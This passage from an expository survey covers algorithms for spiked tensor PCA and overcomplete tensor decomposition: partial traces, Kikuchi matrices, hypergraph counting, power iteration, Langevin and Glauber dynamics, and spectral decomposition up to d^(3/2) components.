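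The remaining logarithmic factor turned out to be an artefact of the analysis. Bandeira describes how a newer inequality for random matrices bounds the norm of Σᵢ Gᵢ ⊗ Gᵢ without this factor.

### Partial traces

A general semidefinite program is far too slow for large tensors, and even the matrix Σᵢ Yᵢ ⊗ Yᵢ, built from the slices of the observed tensor, has d⁴ entries. Hopkins, Schramm and colleagues (2016), in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs*, compress it to a d × d matrix by a partial trace, which replaces one factor of each product by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

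P = Σᵢ tr(Yᵢ) · Yᵢ.

The trace of slice i is λ√d · θᵢ plus the sum of d independent Gaussians, which has size √d. The d traces form a vector t that is weakly correlated with θ. For d = 10,000 and λ = 20, the correlation is about 0.2, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The entries of t are the weights in P. The signal parts of the slices add up to about λ²d · θθᵀ. The noise parts add up to a random matrix whose entries are about as large as the length of t, which is about d, so its norm is of order √d · d = d^(3/2). The weights depend on some of the same noise, but on average this only adds a multiple of the identity. The signal therefore stands out from the noise once λ is of order d^(1/4), as before.

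The algorithm reads the tensor twice, once for the traces and once for the weighted sum, and then computes one eigenvector of a d × d matrix. It runs in time of order d³, which is linear in the input size, but the proof loses a factor of √log d in the signal strength.

For even k, a partial trace is even simpler. For k = 4, it sets the first two indices equal and sums over them. The signal becomes λ√d · θθᵀ, because the squares of the entries of θ add up to one. Each noise entry is a sum of d Gaussians and has size √d, so the noise matrix has norm 2d. The threshold is λ = √d, the same as for unfolding, but for d = 100 the matrix is 100 × 100 instead of 10,000 × 10,000. Partial traces are also useful for single-index data, where the tensor comes from averages over samples.

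### The Kikuchi hierarchy

Unfolding and partial traces run in time close to the size of the input. Higher-degree sum-of-squares relaxations are slower but tolerate a weaker signal, though their analysis is intricate. Wein and colleagues introduced a simpler family of matrices derived from the Kikuchi free energy, an approximation from statistical physics that accounts for correlations within groups of variables. The level L is the size of these groups.

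Assume that k is even and that the entries of θ are ±1/√d, and let xᵢ = ±1 be the sign of θᵢ. Take the noise symmetric and use only tensor entries with k different indices. There is one such entry Y_S for every set S of k indices, and it has the form

Y_S = β · x_S + noise, with β = λ · d^((1−k)/2),

where x_S is the product of the signs in S. The level-L Kikuchi matrix K has one row and one column for every set of L indices. For two such sets I and J, let I△J be the set of indices that belong to exactly one of them. If I△J has k elements, the matrix entry K(I, J) is the tensor entry Y_(I△J). Otherwise it is zero.

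When d = 6, k = 4 and L = 3, there are 20 sets of three indices, so the matrix is 20 × 20. For I = {1, 2, 3} and J = {1, 4, 5}, the four indices that belong to only one of the sets form I△J = {2, 3, 4, 5}, so K(I, J) = Y₂₃₄₅. For the same I and J = {1, 2, 4}, I△J = {3, 4} has only two indices rather than four, so the entry is zero. The signal in Y₂₃₄₅ is β · x₂x₃x₄x₅, which equals β · x_I · x_J because the sign x₁ appears twice in x_I · x_J and cancels.

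The cancellation works in every entry, so a single vector, the one with entries x_I, fits the whole signal part of the matrix. Every row has the same number R of non-zero entries. To get from I to J one removes k/2 of the L indices and replaces them by k/2 of the other d − L, so

R = C(L, k/2) · C(d − L, k/2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. In the example R = 3 · 3 = 9. Multiplying the signal part by the vector of the x_I gives βR times the same vector, so the signal has an eigenvalue of βR. The detection algorithm computes the largest eigenvalue of K and reports a signal if it exceeds βR/2.

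Recovery takes one more step. Wein and colleagues compute the leading eigenvector v of K. Whenever I and J differ only in that I contains i where J contains j, the product v_I · v_J is evidence about whether xᵢ and xⱼ have the same sign. Summing these products for each pair (i, j) gives a d × d matrix, whose leading eigenvector is the estimate of θ. At high levels, the signal part has other eigenvalues very close to βR, so v need not resemble the vector of the x_I. The method still works because the eigenvectors for those other eigenvalues also contain information about the signs.

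The matrix has C(d, L) rows, so the running time is d^O(L). A matrix with a row for every set of any size would have 2^d rows. Its eigenvectors would correspond exactly to the 2^d sign patterns and its eigenvalues would be their scores, so its leading eigenvector would give the result of an exhaustive search. The level-L matrix is a small part of this full matrix.

### A lost logarithm

The threshold of the level-L method depends on the norm of the noise part of K. Each row contains R Gaussians of variance one, and the norm would be 2√R if they were all independent. But the matrix has far more non-zero entries than the tensor has entries, so each tensor entry appears in many places and the Gaussians are not all independent.

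Wein and colleagues used a general inequality for random matrices, which allows for any pattern of repetition. Such an inequality must also cover the worst case, for instance a diagonal matrix with N independent Gaussians on the diagonal. Each row has just one non-zero entry, yet the norm is about √(2 log N), because one of the N numbers is likely to be that large. For a matrix with C(d, L) rows, this adds a factor of order √(L log d) to √R. Since R is of order (dL)^(k/2) when L is much smaller than d, the signal eigenvalue βR exceeds the bound once

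λ ≥ constant · √(log d) · (d/L)^((k−2)/4).

Raising the level L changes the bound by a factor of L^(−(k−2)/4), which is only a constant when L is constant, while √(log d) grows without limit. For large d, the bound for L = 100 is therefore worse than the known threshold for unfolding. With k = 4, the gain of √L outweighs the √(log d) loss only when L exceeds log d, and then the running time d^O(L) is no longer polynomial. Bandeira and colleagues listed the question as an open problem and noted that the logarithm hid any effect at constant level. Wein and colleagues had conjectured in 2019 that the logarithm is an artefact and the gain is real.

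Partial progress came from free probability, a theory of large random matrices that are far from commuting. For levels from k/2 to about 3k/4, Bandeira gives the exact threshold as β = 1/√R. For k = 8, this range contains levels 4 and 5. R is five times larger at level 5 than at level 4, so the required signal falls by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But the range is too short to show what happens as L grows.

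Kothari and Xu (2025), in *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices*, settled the conjecture by proving that the noise norm is of order √(R · L) for all L up to a small power of d. This is √L times larger than the free probability prediction and √(log d) times smaller than the bound from the general inequality. They also describe an earlier attempt by Bandeira and Petar Nizić-Nikolac, whose bound had no logarithm but grew so fast with L that removing the logarithm brought no gain. The table compares the bounds for fixed k and omits constants.

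| Bound on the noise norm, divided by √R | Signal strength λ that suffices | Levels covered |
|---|---|---|
| √(L log d), Wein and colleagues | √(log d) · (d/L)^((k−2)/4) | all |
| L^(k/4), Bandeira and Nizić-Nikolac | d^((k−2)/4) | all |
| √L, Kothari and Xu | (d/L)^((k−2)/4) | up to a small power of d |

The factor √L can be explained by counting walks. The average trace of a high power of the noise matrix gives an estimate of its norm, and computing that average amounts to counting closed walks among the sets of L indices. Each step of a walk swaps k/2 indices for new ones, and only walks that use every tensor entry an even number of times survive the averaging. In the most common ones, each swap is later reversed exactly. If two swaps involve the same position in the set, the walk has to reverse the later one first. In an ordinary random matrix, the dominant walks always reverse their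 steps in this order, which gives the norm 2√R. But with k = 4 and L = 4, a walk from {1, 2, 3, 4} can swap {1, 2} for {5, 6}, then {3, 4} for {7, 8}, and undo the two swaps in either order. A larger set has room for m such independent swaps, with m proportional to L. They can be undone in m! orders, and because the walk has 2m steps, this raises the norm by a factor of about (m!)^(1/(2m)), which is of order √m and therefore of order √L.

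When L is smaller than k, two swaps always overlap and the effect disappears. In *Convergence of Kikuchi matrices to Γ-independent and q-Gaussian limits*, Bandeira, Kunisky and colleagues (2026) made this precise by finding the limiting eigenvalue distribution for every fixed L and k. It is a semicircle when L < k and has a different shape when L ≥ k. They also extended the norm bound to levels as high as d/log² d, up to a constant that depends on k.

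Odd orders needed extra work, as they had for unfolding. Kothari and Xu use the Cauchy–Schwarz trick again, building each matrix entry from products of two tensor entries that share an index, and obtain the same trade-off. Their results cover recovery as well as detection.

### Counting hypergraphs

Li (2025), in *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA*, reached the same conclusion independently, less than two weeks earlier and by a different algorithm. It contains no large matrix. It adds up products of tensor entries in which every index occurs exactly twice. For k = 3, one such product is

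Y_abc · Y_ade · Y_bdf · Y_cef,

with six different indices a to f. Every sign appears twice and cancels, so the signal contributes β⁴ to the average of this product, whatever θ is. In pure noise the average is zero. One can draw the product as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges may join more than two vertices. Here there are six vertices and four edges of three vertices each.

Whether the sum reveals a signal depends on how many such products there are. Write λ = c · d^((k−2)/4), so that c is the constant in question and β = c · d^(−k/4). A shape with E edges has V = kE/2 vertices, and there are about d^V/a ways to place it on the d indices, where a is the number of symmetries of the shape. The sum over all placements has mean (d^V/a) · β^E under the signal and standard deviation √(d^V/a) under pure noise. In the ratio of the two, all powers of d cancel, and what remains is

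c^E/√a.

For matrices (k = 2), the only connected shape of this kind is a cycle, with a = 2E. The ratio grows with E if c > 1 and shrinks if c ≤ 1, so cycles of any length are useless below the BBP transition at λ = 1. For k ≥ 3, a single shape is equally weak when c < 1, but the number of shapes grows faster than exponentially with E. If the sums for different shapes were independent, one could pool them, and the number of shapes would eventually outweigh the factor c^E for any c > 0, though a smaller c would require larger shapes.

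Turning this into an algorithm is difficult because the sums for different shapes are not independent once a signal is present, and because naively counting shapes whose size grows with d takes more than polynomial time. Li addresses both problems by restricting the family of shapes. The chosen shapes overlap little enough for pooling to work, and they are close enough to trees for a randomised method called colour coding to estimate the sums quickly. Colour coding assigns colours to the indices at random and counts only the placements in which all colours differ. Li proves that for every constant c > 0 there is an algorithm with running time d^(C+o(1)), where C depends on c, that detects the signal reliably, and another that achieves weak recovery. Applying the tensor once to the resulting estimate makes the recovery strong.

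The Kikuchi norm bound also certifies that pure noise contains no high-scoring sign pattern, something the hypergraph sums don't do. But Li's argument shows directly why matrices have a sharp threshold and higher-order tensors don't.

### The price of a weaker signal

For k = 4, the trade-off is λ = constant · √(d/L). Halving the required signal means quadrupling L, which also roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time d^O(L). Counting hypergraphs gives the same factor, because the required size of the shapes grows like c^(−4/(k−2)), which is 1/c² for k = 4. The number of samples, n = λ²d, is of order d²/L, so an algorithm at level 4L needs a quarter as many samples as one at level L. For k = 6, the signal threshold is proportional to 1/L, so doubling L halves it.

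No single constant c separates the easy signal strengths from the hard ones. For every c > 0, some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds at λ = c · d^((k−2)/4), but no fixed exponent in the running time is known to be enough for all c. An exact constant only makes sense for a particular algorithm or running time.

The gain has little practical use. For d = 100, the Kikuchi matrix at level 4 has about 3.9 million rows, which a large computer can handle because most entries are zero. At level 16, which would halve the required signal, it has more than 10^18 rows.

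To lower the power of d, and not just the constant, L itself must grow like a power of d. With L = d^δ the threshold becomes

λ = constant · d^((1−δ)(k−2)/4),

and the running time is about 2^(d^δ), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For k = 4 and δ = 1/2, the method needs λ of order d^(1/4) instead of d^(1/2), with a running time exponential in √d. As δ approaches 1, the signal strength falls to the constant order at which exhaustive search succeeds, and the running time becomes exponential in d. Wein and colleagues expect this curve to be the best possible, and lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithm support them.

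The trade-off at constant L also matters for quantum computing. Kothari and Xu point to a recent quantum algorithm that finds the leading eigenvector of a Kikuchi matrix in roughly the fourth root of the time that classical power iteration takes. This speedup is useful only if a higher level succeeds at some signal strengths where a lower one fails, and their theorem shows that such signal strengths exist.

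## Can gradient methods and Markov chains match spectral methods on a spiked tensor?

Gradient methods and Markov chains can match spectral methods, but the standard versions probably don't. Both are local methods, which keep a current guess x and improve it in small steps, using only how the score ⟨Y, x^⊗k⟩ changes near x. From a random starting point, the usual local methods have guarantees only for λ of order d^((k−2)/2), the square of the d^((k−2)/4) that spectral methods need. In October 2026, Das and Schramm proved that a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, reaches the spectral threshold if one averages its path over time.

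### Why a random start is hard

Power iteration shows the difficulty most simply. It repeats the step that sharpens a rough estimate after unfolding: apply the tensor to k − 1 copies of the current unit vector x and rescale the result to length one. If x has overlap m = ⟨θ, x⟩ with the hidden vector, the signal part of the result is λ√d · m^(k−1) · θ. The noise part has length about √d, but if x is independent of the noise, its component along θ is only of order one. A random start has an overlap of about d^(−1/2), so the signal contributes

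λ√d · d^(−(k−1)/2) = λ · d^(−(k−2)/2)

along θ. This exceeds the noise only if λ is above d^((k−2)/2). For k = 3 and d = 10,000, the initial overlap is 0.01 and the signal contributes λ/100, so λ has to be about 100. Spectral methods need about 10.

Above that value the overlap grows very fast. Let a = √d · m, and let γ be the ratio of λ to d^((k−2)/2). While the overlap is small, one step changes a to γa^(k−1) plus a Gaussian of order one. With k = 3, γ = 2 and a = 1, the signal alone takes a to 2, then 8, then 128, which exceeds the maximum of √d when d = 10,000. With γ = 1/2, the signal alone shrinks a to 0.5 and then 0.125, so the noise dominates.

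Montanari and Richard predicted the threshold d^((k−2)/2) from a heuristic argument of this kind, but could prove success only at d^((k−1)/2). Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, confirmed the prediction for a fixed number of steps. Starting from overlap m, power iteration converges to θ if λ|m|^(k−2) is larger than a small power of d. If λ|m|^(k−2) is smaller than the inverse of such a power, the output looks like a random vector. We will call the condition that λ|m|^(k−2) be at least of order one the escape condition.

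In *Sharp Analysis of Power Iteration for Tensor PCA*, Wu and Zhou (2024) found that with polynomially many steps, the iteration succeeds even when γ is smaller than one by a power of log d. Below the threshold, each step amounts to a fresh random start. Eventually one has an unusually large overlap, with a above γ^(−1/(k−2)), and the growth begins. A Gaussian exceeds this level with probability of about exp(−½γ^(−2/(k−2))), so the wait is at most about exp(½γ^(−2/(k−2))) steps, or about 90 for k = 3 and γ = 1/3. The wait stays polynomial as long as γ is well above (log d)^(−(k−2)/2), and Wu and Zhou conjecture that it is longer than polynomial below that. They also give a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing λ. It ends the iteration once two successive vectors have a correlation of at least 1/2, which random vectors in high dimension almost never do.

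### Gradient flow and Langevin dynamics

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, analysed two methods that move continuously over the sphere. Gradient flow follows the gradient of the score uphill. Langevin dynamics adds random motion to it, and an inverse temperature β sets the balance between the two, from purely random motion at β = 0 to gradient flow at β = ∞. For finite β, the overlap changes at a rate of roughly

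βkλ · m^(k−1) − m + (the effect of the noise tensor).

The term −m comes from the random motion. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, the set of points with zero overlap, so random motion leads back there. The first term outweighs the second when βkλm^(k−2) > 1, which is the same escape condition as before.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that both methods succeed if λ exceeds d^((k−2)/2) by a factor of any fixed positive power of d. Starting from a uniformly random point with positive overlap, they reach a correlation with θ as close to one as desired, in a time that does not grow with d. The proof requires a starting point independent of the noise, because the noise could otherwise oppose the signal much more strongly. *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization* (2024), which treats tensors with several hidden directions, finds that this independence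 reduces the required number of samples by a factor of d.

Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the poor threshold to the weakness of the signal near the equator rather than to the score's exponentially many local maxima. They kept the noise but replaced the signal term m^k with m raised to an arbitrary real power. For powers below 2, a constant λ is enough for weak recovery despite the local maxima. For k > 2, Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature would need exponential time when λ is below d^((k−2)/2), even without the noise tensor. This second argument doesn't apply to gradient flow, which has no random motion to pull it back and would climb a noiseless landscape from any positive overlap. The noise tensor must therefore be part of the explanation for gradient flow.

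### The conjectured failure below d^((k−2)/2)

The known theorems showing failure apply only to special starting distributions, so none of this proves that Langevin dynamics fails below d^((k−2)/2) when there is noise.

In the long run, Langevin dynamics visits each point with probability proportional to the exponential of β times the score (the Gibbs distribution). The fraction of the sphere whose overlap with θ is near m is about exp(−dm²/2), and the signal multiplies the probability of these points by about exp(βλd · m^k). As long as λm^(k−2) is small, the loss of volume outweighs the gain from the signal. The band around the equator is therefore separated from θ by points with slightly larger overlap, which have far less total probability than the band. Ben Arous and colleagues call this a free energy well. If a chain starts in equilibrium inside the well, its chance of getting out within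 T steps is at most T times the probability of the separating points divided by that of the band.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, when the signal strength is below d^((k−2)/2), Langevin dynamics stays near the equator for longer than any power of d if its start is drawn from the Gibbs distribution of the noise alone, at any fixed finite temperature. But such a start depends on the noise tensor, and nobody would use it in practice. They only conjecture the same behaviour for a uniformly random start, mainly because the Gibbs distribution approaches the uniform one as the temperature rises.

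Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022), in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, applied the argument to chains with β = λ, which sample from the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The well then exists when λ² is below d^((k−2)/2), so the theorem covers only λ below d^((k−2)/4), where no polynomial-time method is known to work. The behaviour of these chains between the two thresholds was open. The paper also supports the idea that volume alone can trap a chain. It constructs regression problems where the posterior has a single peak but local chains still take exponential time from some starting points.

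Ben Arous and colleagues found exceptional points near the equator, which they call equatorial passes, from which Langevin dynamics achieves weak recovery at a constant λ. A proof for uniform starts would therefore have to use the fact that such starts are typical.

### Better starting points

At λ = d^((k−2)/4) the escape condition requires an initial overlap of about d^(−1/4), or 0.1 for d = 10,000. For odd k a partial trace provides it. When k = 3, this is the vector of slice traces Σⱼ Yᵢⱼⱼ, whose correlation with θ is about λ/√d. For general odd k the correlation is about λ · d^(−(k−1)/4), and then

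λm^(k−2) = (λ / d^((k−2)/4))^(k−1).

This is at least one exactly when λ is at or above the spectral threshold.

In *Homotopy Analysis for Tensor PCA* (2016), Anandkumar, Deng, Ge and Mobahi reach this starting point for k = 3 by smoothing. They replace the score at x with its average over a neighbourhood of x, maximise that average, and then shrink the neighbourhood. When the neighbourhood is infinitely large, the maximum lies in the direction of the partial trace.

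Lovig, Sheehan and colleagues (2025), in *Almost-Optimal Local-Search Methods for Sparse Tensor PCA*, use the same start for a greedy search that changes one coordinate at a time. The search accepts a change if the improvement exceeds a random threshold, whereas an ordinary greedy search accepts any improvement. The random thresholds make successive decisions independent, which makes the proof possible. The method reaches the spectral threshold for odd k, up to logarithmic factors. For even k they knew of no equally simple start, though their analysis works from any start with an overlap of d^(−1/4).

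Lovig and colleagues' results on sparse vectors with entries 0 and 1 also show that the failure of particular chains does not mean similar searches must fail. Earlier work had proved that a broad class of low-temperature chains fails on this problem until the signal is far above the spectral threshold, but those chains moved only between vectors with the correct number of non-zero entries. Lovig and colleagues let the search pass through vectors with any number of non-zero entries, subtract a penalty for that number from the score, and choose the starting point carefully. Their searches succeed down to the threshold for every k ≥ 2, again up to logarithmic factors.

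### Averaged gradient descent

A partial trace uses the structure of the tensor directly, which raises the question of whether a local method could find such a start by itself. Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances*, proposed averaging the gradient over many distant points. Their algorithm starts with a centre at the origin. In each step it draws R random points on the sphere around the centre, averages their gradients and moves the centre along the average. Once the centre reaches the sphere, all the points coincide and the method becomes ordinary gradient descent.

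The noise parts of the gradients at distant points are nearly independent, so averaging reduces them. For odd k, the signal parts all point towards θ, because m^(k−1) is never negative. With infinitely many points, the first averaged gradient is a partial trace. When k = 3, for example, the gradient contains the products xⱼxₗ, which average to zero over the sphere unless j = l, leaving only the entries Yᵢⱼⱼ. For even k, the gradients at x and −x cancel, so Biroli and colleagues instead average the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This gives a spiked matrix whose outlying eigenvector appears at λ of order d^((k−2)/4).

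With finitely many points, they estimate a threshold of

d^((k−2)/2) · R^(−(k−2)/(2(k−1))).

For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this is 100 for a single point, about 32 for 100 points and 10 for 10,000 points, up to constants. Using more than d^((k−1)/2) points brings no further gain, because all the points share one noise tensor and its average gradient does not vanish.

The evidence was heuristic and numerical. In simulations with k = 3 and dimensions from 30 to 2,000, the threshold grew like d^(1/4). A run's success depended mainly on λm when the centre reached the sphere. The critical value of λm was about 0.33 in the paper's normalisation, not far from 0.43, the value at which a bound on the number of spurious minima shows that there cannot be exponentially many.

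### Averaging a Markov chain over time

Das and Schramm obtain the average from a single chain and prove that the method works. The first part of their work treats hidden vectors with entries ±1/√d and uses Glauber dynamics, a chain on sign vectors. The chain repeatedly picks a random coordinate i and redraws its sign, choosing +1 with probability (1 + tanh(βgᵢ))/2. Here gᵢ is half the difference between the scores for the two signs, scaled so that the noise makes it of order one. At β = 0 both signs are equally likely, while at large β the chain nearly always chooses the sign with the higher score. One unit of time contains about d draws.

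For odd k, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Start from a uniformly random sign vector and run the chain at a very high temperature, with β of about 1/(λd^(k/2)).
2. Average the states over the whole run and take the sign of each coordinate of the average.
3. Run the chain from there at a constant temperature, for a time of order log d, and return the final state.

Das and Schramm proved that this achieves strong recovery once λ exceeds a sufficiently large constant times d^((k−2)/4).

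In the first step the coins are almost fair, each with a small bias proportional to gᵢ, and at any moment the state is no closer to θ than a random vector. But because the chain moves over the entire set of sign vectors, the time average of coordinate i is close to β times the average of gᵢ over that set. This time average is a discrete form of the average gradient of Biroli and colleagues. Averaging raises the signal-to-noise ratio in each coordinate from about λ · d^(−(k−1)/2) to about λ · d^(−(k−1)/4). For k = 3, d = 10,000 and λ = 10, the ratio rises from 0.001 to 0.1, just enough for the escape condition.

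The two runs need different temperatures. At the first, the signal is far too weak to make the chain climb, and at the second, the chain would stay near a poor starting point too long to explore the whole space.

The hard part of the proof concerns the second run. In the worst case, the noise tensor changes the overlap at a rate of order one, so the signal is guaranteed to outweigh the noise only once m exceeds about λ^(−1/(k−1)). In the example this threshold is 0.32, but the run starts at 0.1. The starting point might lie near a local maximum of the noise, since both come from the same tensor. Das and Schramm show that the starting point depends on the noise only through its linear part, which is independent of the rest. They then compare the run with one on a tensor of pure noise, where the path is independent of θ and the noise therefore moves the overlap at a rate of only about d^(−1/2).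 This estimate carries over to the real run but weakens as the signal's accumulated influence grows, so they use it only until the overlap is large enough for the worst-case bound.

When k is even, x and −x have the same score, so the time average carries no information. The algorithm instead averages the products xᵢxⱼ and starts the second run from the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix. This eigenvector has constant correlation with θ, which makes the second run easy to analyse. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to x before forming the products gives a single algorithm for all k ≥ 3, odd or even. An online update can compute the eigenvector during the run, so the method stores only the current state and one extra vector.

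In the second part, Das and Schramm prove the same result for Langevin dynamics and arbitrary hidden vectors on the sphere. The running times that their theorems require, with factors smaller than any power of d left out of the averaging times, are:

| Chain | Averaging time, odd k | Averaging time, version for all k | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glauber dynamics, sign vectors | d^(2k) | d^(2k+2) | log d |
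| Langevin dynamics, sphere | d^(2k−2) | d^(2k) | constant |

These running times are polynomial but very long. For Glauber dynamics with odd k, the first run takes about d^(3k) operations, compared with d^k for spectral methods. With k = 3 and d = 100, that is 10^18 operations compared with 10^6. Das and Schramm think the long times are an artifact of their analysis, which requires a temperature so high that the bias takes very long to appear.

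### What the result changes

Local methods are no longer worse than spectral methods in the power of d, even from an uninformative start. For this problem, the first run is roughly a slow way to compute a partial trace, but the chain uses only differences in score between neighbouring states, so it would run unchanged on any other score function. Das and Schramm conjecture that the chain also reaches the best known threshold for planted k-XOR, the problem of recovering hidden signs from noisy products of k of them.

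Averaging brings local methods to d^((k−2)/4) but no further, so the gap to the statistical threshold is as wide as before. Even at that scaling, local methods don't quite match the best spectral methods. The methods of Kothari and Xu and of Li can make the constant in front of d^((k−2)/4) arbitrarily small with more running time, but the averaged chain is only guaranteed to work when the constant is large.

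The conjecture about fixed temperatures also stands, because the new algorithm changes the temperature and starts its second run from an average, not from a state of the chain. It is not known whether changing the temperature gradually, without averaging, would be enough. Das and Schramm believe that this fails when λ is well below d^((k−2)/2), because single states carry almost no information at high temperature and the chain stays near the equator at low temperature. A proof that it fails would also settle the conjecture of Ben Arous and colleagues, but arguments from free energy wells seem too weak to provide one.

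## How many components can be recovered when a tensor is decomposed?

Polynomial-time algorithms can recover about d^(3/2) random components from a tensor of order 3, although the tensor determines up to order d² of them. If the components are not random, the best guarantee is slightly below 2d.

The task is to split a tensor

T = a₁^⊗3 + a₂^⊗3 + … + a_r^⊗3

into its r terms. The components a₁, …, a_r are unknown unit vectors in d dimensions. The algorithm sees T exactly and has to return the components, in any order. If T comes from the third-order moments of a mixture model or a topic model, the largest feasible r limits how many clusters or topics the method can learn.

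The same task is not well defined for matrices, because different components can give the same matrix. For example, the sum of all aᵢaᵢᵀ is the identity matrix whenever the aᵢ form an orthonormal basis. For order-3 tensors, however, *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) cites a theorem that the decomposition is unique for almost all choices of components as long as r is below some constant times d². Uniqueness is impossible if r grows faster than d², because r components have rd coordinates and the tensor has only d³ entries.

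### The other components as noise

A spiked tensor is one component plus Gaussian noise. Here there is no noise, but for an algorithm that is looking for a₁, the other r − 1 terms play that role. If the components are random, each entry of aᵢ^⊗3 has size d^(−3/2), and the other terms add up to entries of size √r · d^(−3/2). Dividing T by this number gives noise entries of order one and a signal of λ√d · a₁^⊗3, with

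λ = d/√r.

For order 3, the thresholds on the signal strength λ for recovering a single spike are 1 for exhaustive search, d^(1/4) for spectral methods and d^(1/2) for power iteration from a random start. They correspond to limits of d², d^(3/2) and d on the number of components r. For d = 10,000, these limits are 100 million, one million and 10,000.

The calculation wrongly treats the other components as independent Gaussian noise, so it is not a proof, but it gives the right power of d in all three cases. For instance, Hopkins and colleagues report that power iteration has polynomial-time guarantees for r up to any constant multiple of d, with a running time exponential in that constant.

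### From d components to d^(3/2)

The classical algorithm is simultaneous diagonalisation. It contracts T with a random vector g, which gives the d × d matrix

Σᵢ ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ · aᵢaᵢᵀ.

If the components are orthonormal, they are eigenvectors of this matrix, and the random weights ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ are the eigenvalues that distinguish them. Comparing two such contractions extends the method to any linearly independent components. But a d × d matrix has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors, so the method can recover at most d components. A tensor with r > d components is called overcomplete.

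Overcomplete algorithms replace each aᵢ by its square aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ, a vector with d² coordinates. Two random components have an inner product of about 1/√d, and their squares have an inner product of about 1/d. The squares are therefore close to orthogonal even when r is much larger than d, except along one shared direction, which the algorithms can project away. The order-6 tensor Σᵢ aᵢ^⊗6 is an order-3 tensor in the squares, so it could be diagonalised as before. The difficulty is approximating it from T, which has only order 3.

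In 2015 Ge and Ma showed that sum-of-squares relaxations handle r up to about d^(3/2), but in time d^O(log d), which is more than polynomial. A year later, Hopkins and colleagues gave a much faster algorithm that stops at about d^(4/3). It combines three copies of T and a random vector g into a d² × d² matrix

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aᵢ ⊗ aⱼ)(aᵢ ⊗ aⱼ)ᵀ.

The terms with i = j contain the squares, with random weights of order one. The terms with i ≠ j are noise. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the limit to the weights of the noise terms, which are about √r/d and give the noise a norm of about r^(3/2)/d². The noise is smaller than the signal only when r is below d^(4/3), or about 215,000 when d = 10,000. With a million components and the same d, the noise would be ten times as large as the signal.

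Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, were the first to recover d^(3/2) components in polynomial time, up to logarithmic factors. They look for a pseudo-expectation over unit vectors u that is consistent with T, and use its moments of order 6 in place of the true ones. An arbitrary consistent solution can make the diagonalisation fail, for example by shifting all the components slightly towards one fixed vector w, which would then dominate the spectrum. They therefore add constraints that force the solution to spread out evenly, as a high-entropy distribution would. The method also tolerates some noise in T, but Ding and colleagues put its running time at (rd)^C with C at least 12, which is at least 10^60 operations for d = 100 and r = 1,000.

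### A spectral algorithm, step by step

Ding and colleagues reach the same number of components with ordinary linear algebra. They start from Σᵢ Tᵢ ⊗ Tᵢ, a smaller version of the matrix above, built from the slices of T. This matrix was also used to solve the case of one spike. It joins two copies of T along one index, which gives the weights wᵢⱼ = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. These are only about 1/√d for i ≠ j. The norm of the noise falls to about r/d^(3/2), so the signal stays larger than the noise up to the desired r.

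Unfortunately, all the squares now have the same weight, and the rotation problem returns: the matrix reveals the space that they span but not the individual vectors. A random contraction would separate them, but contracting this order-4 tensor leaves a d × d matrix, which is too small for r > d components. The algorithm therefore goes up to order 6:

1. Take one central copy of T and join each of its three indices to another copy. The result is Σᵢ aᵢ^⊗6 plus cross terms, and the norm of the cross terms is still about r/d^(3/2). Reshape it into a d³ × d³ matrix and keep only the r leading eigenvectors.
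2. Limit the norm of certain rectangular reshapings of this matrix to one. Together with the truncation, this keeps the noise from building up in the next step.
3. Contract with a random vector of length d². This gives a d² × d² matrix in which the squares have random weights. If one weight happens to stand out, the top eigenvector is close to aᵢ ⊗ aᵢ and reveals aᵢ. About d² trials with fresh random vectors find 99% of the components.
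4. Sharpen each estimate by power iteration on T, which reduces its error to about √r/d.
5. Subtract the recovered components from the order-6 tensor and repeat from step 2 for the remaining 1%.

The sharpening is needed because the errors of the subtracted components add up. After power iteration, their total effect is about r²/d³, which is small when r is well below d^(3/2).

The algorithm takes about d^6.05 operations, or about 10^12 for d = 100. To avoid writing out all d⁶ entries of the full d³ × d³ matrix, it multiplies vectors by the matrix through a series of smaller matrix products.

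### Is d^(3/2) a real barrier?

*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gave the first evidence that decomposing typical tensors with more components is hard. Researchers had suspected this threshold since 2015, but their usual tools did not apply. Most lower bounds for recovery show that no efficient test can tell the signal from pure noise, which implies that no efficient method can recover it. In tensor decomposition, however, detection is easy far beyond the point where recovery becomes impossible.

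To see this, let the components have entries ±1 and compare T with a Gaussian tensor of the same mean and covariance. Take the product

T_abc · T_ade · T_bdf · T_cef,

which also appears in Li's algorithm for the spiked tensor. The signs cancel again, so its average is r here and zero for the Gaussian tensor. An entry of T has size √r, so the product has size r². Summed over the roughly d⁶ choices of indices, the average is r · d⁶ and the random fluctuation about r² · d³. The test therefore works for r up to about d³. For d = 10,000 it notices the structure with almost 10^12 components, although the decomposition stops being unique at around 10^8.

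Wein therefore had to treat recovery directly. A polynomial in the entries of T always returns the same answer for the same tensor, and nothing in T says which component to return. So Wein makes one of them slightly larger:

T = (1 + δ) · a₁^⊗k + a₂^⊗k + … + a_r^⊗k.

The entries of the components are random signs, δ is a constant such as 0.1, and the task is to estimate a₁. If r grows more slowly than d^(k/2), some polynomial of degree proportional to log d estimates a₁ with vanishing error. The polynomial multiplies copies of T together in a network. With D copies, the largest component has (1 + δ)^D times the weight of any other, so when D is large enough it outweighs all the others combined.

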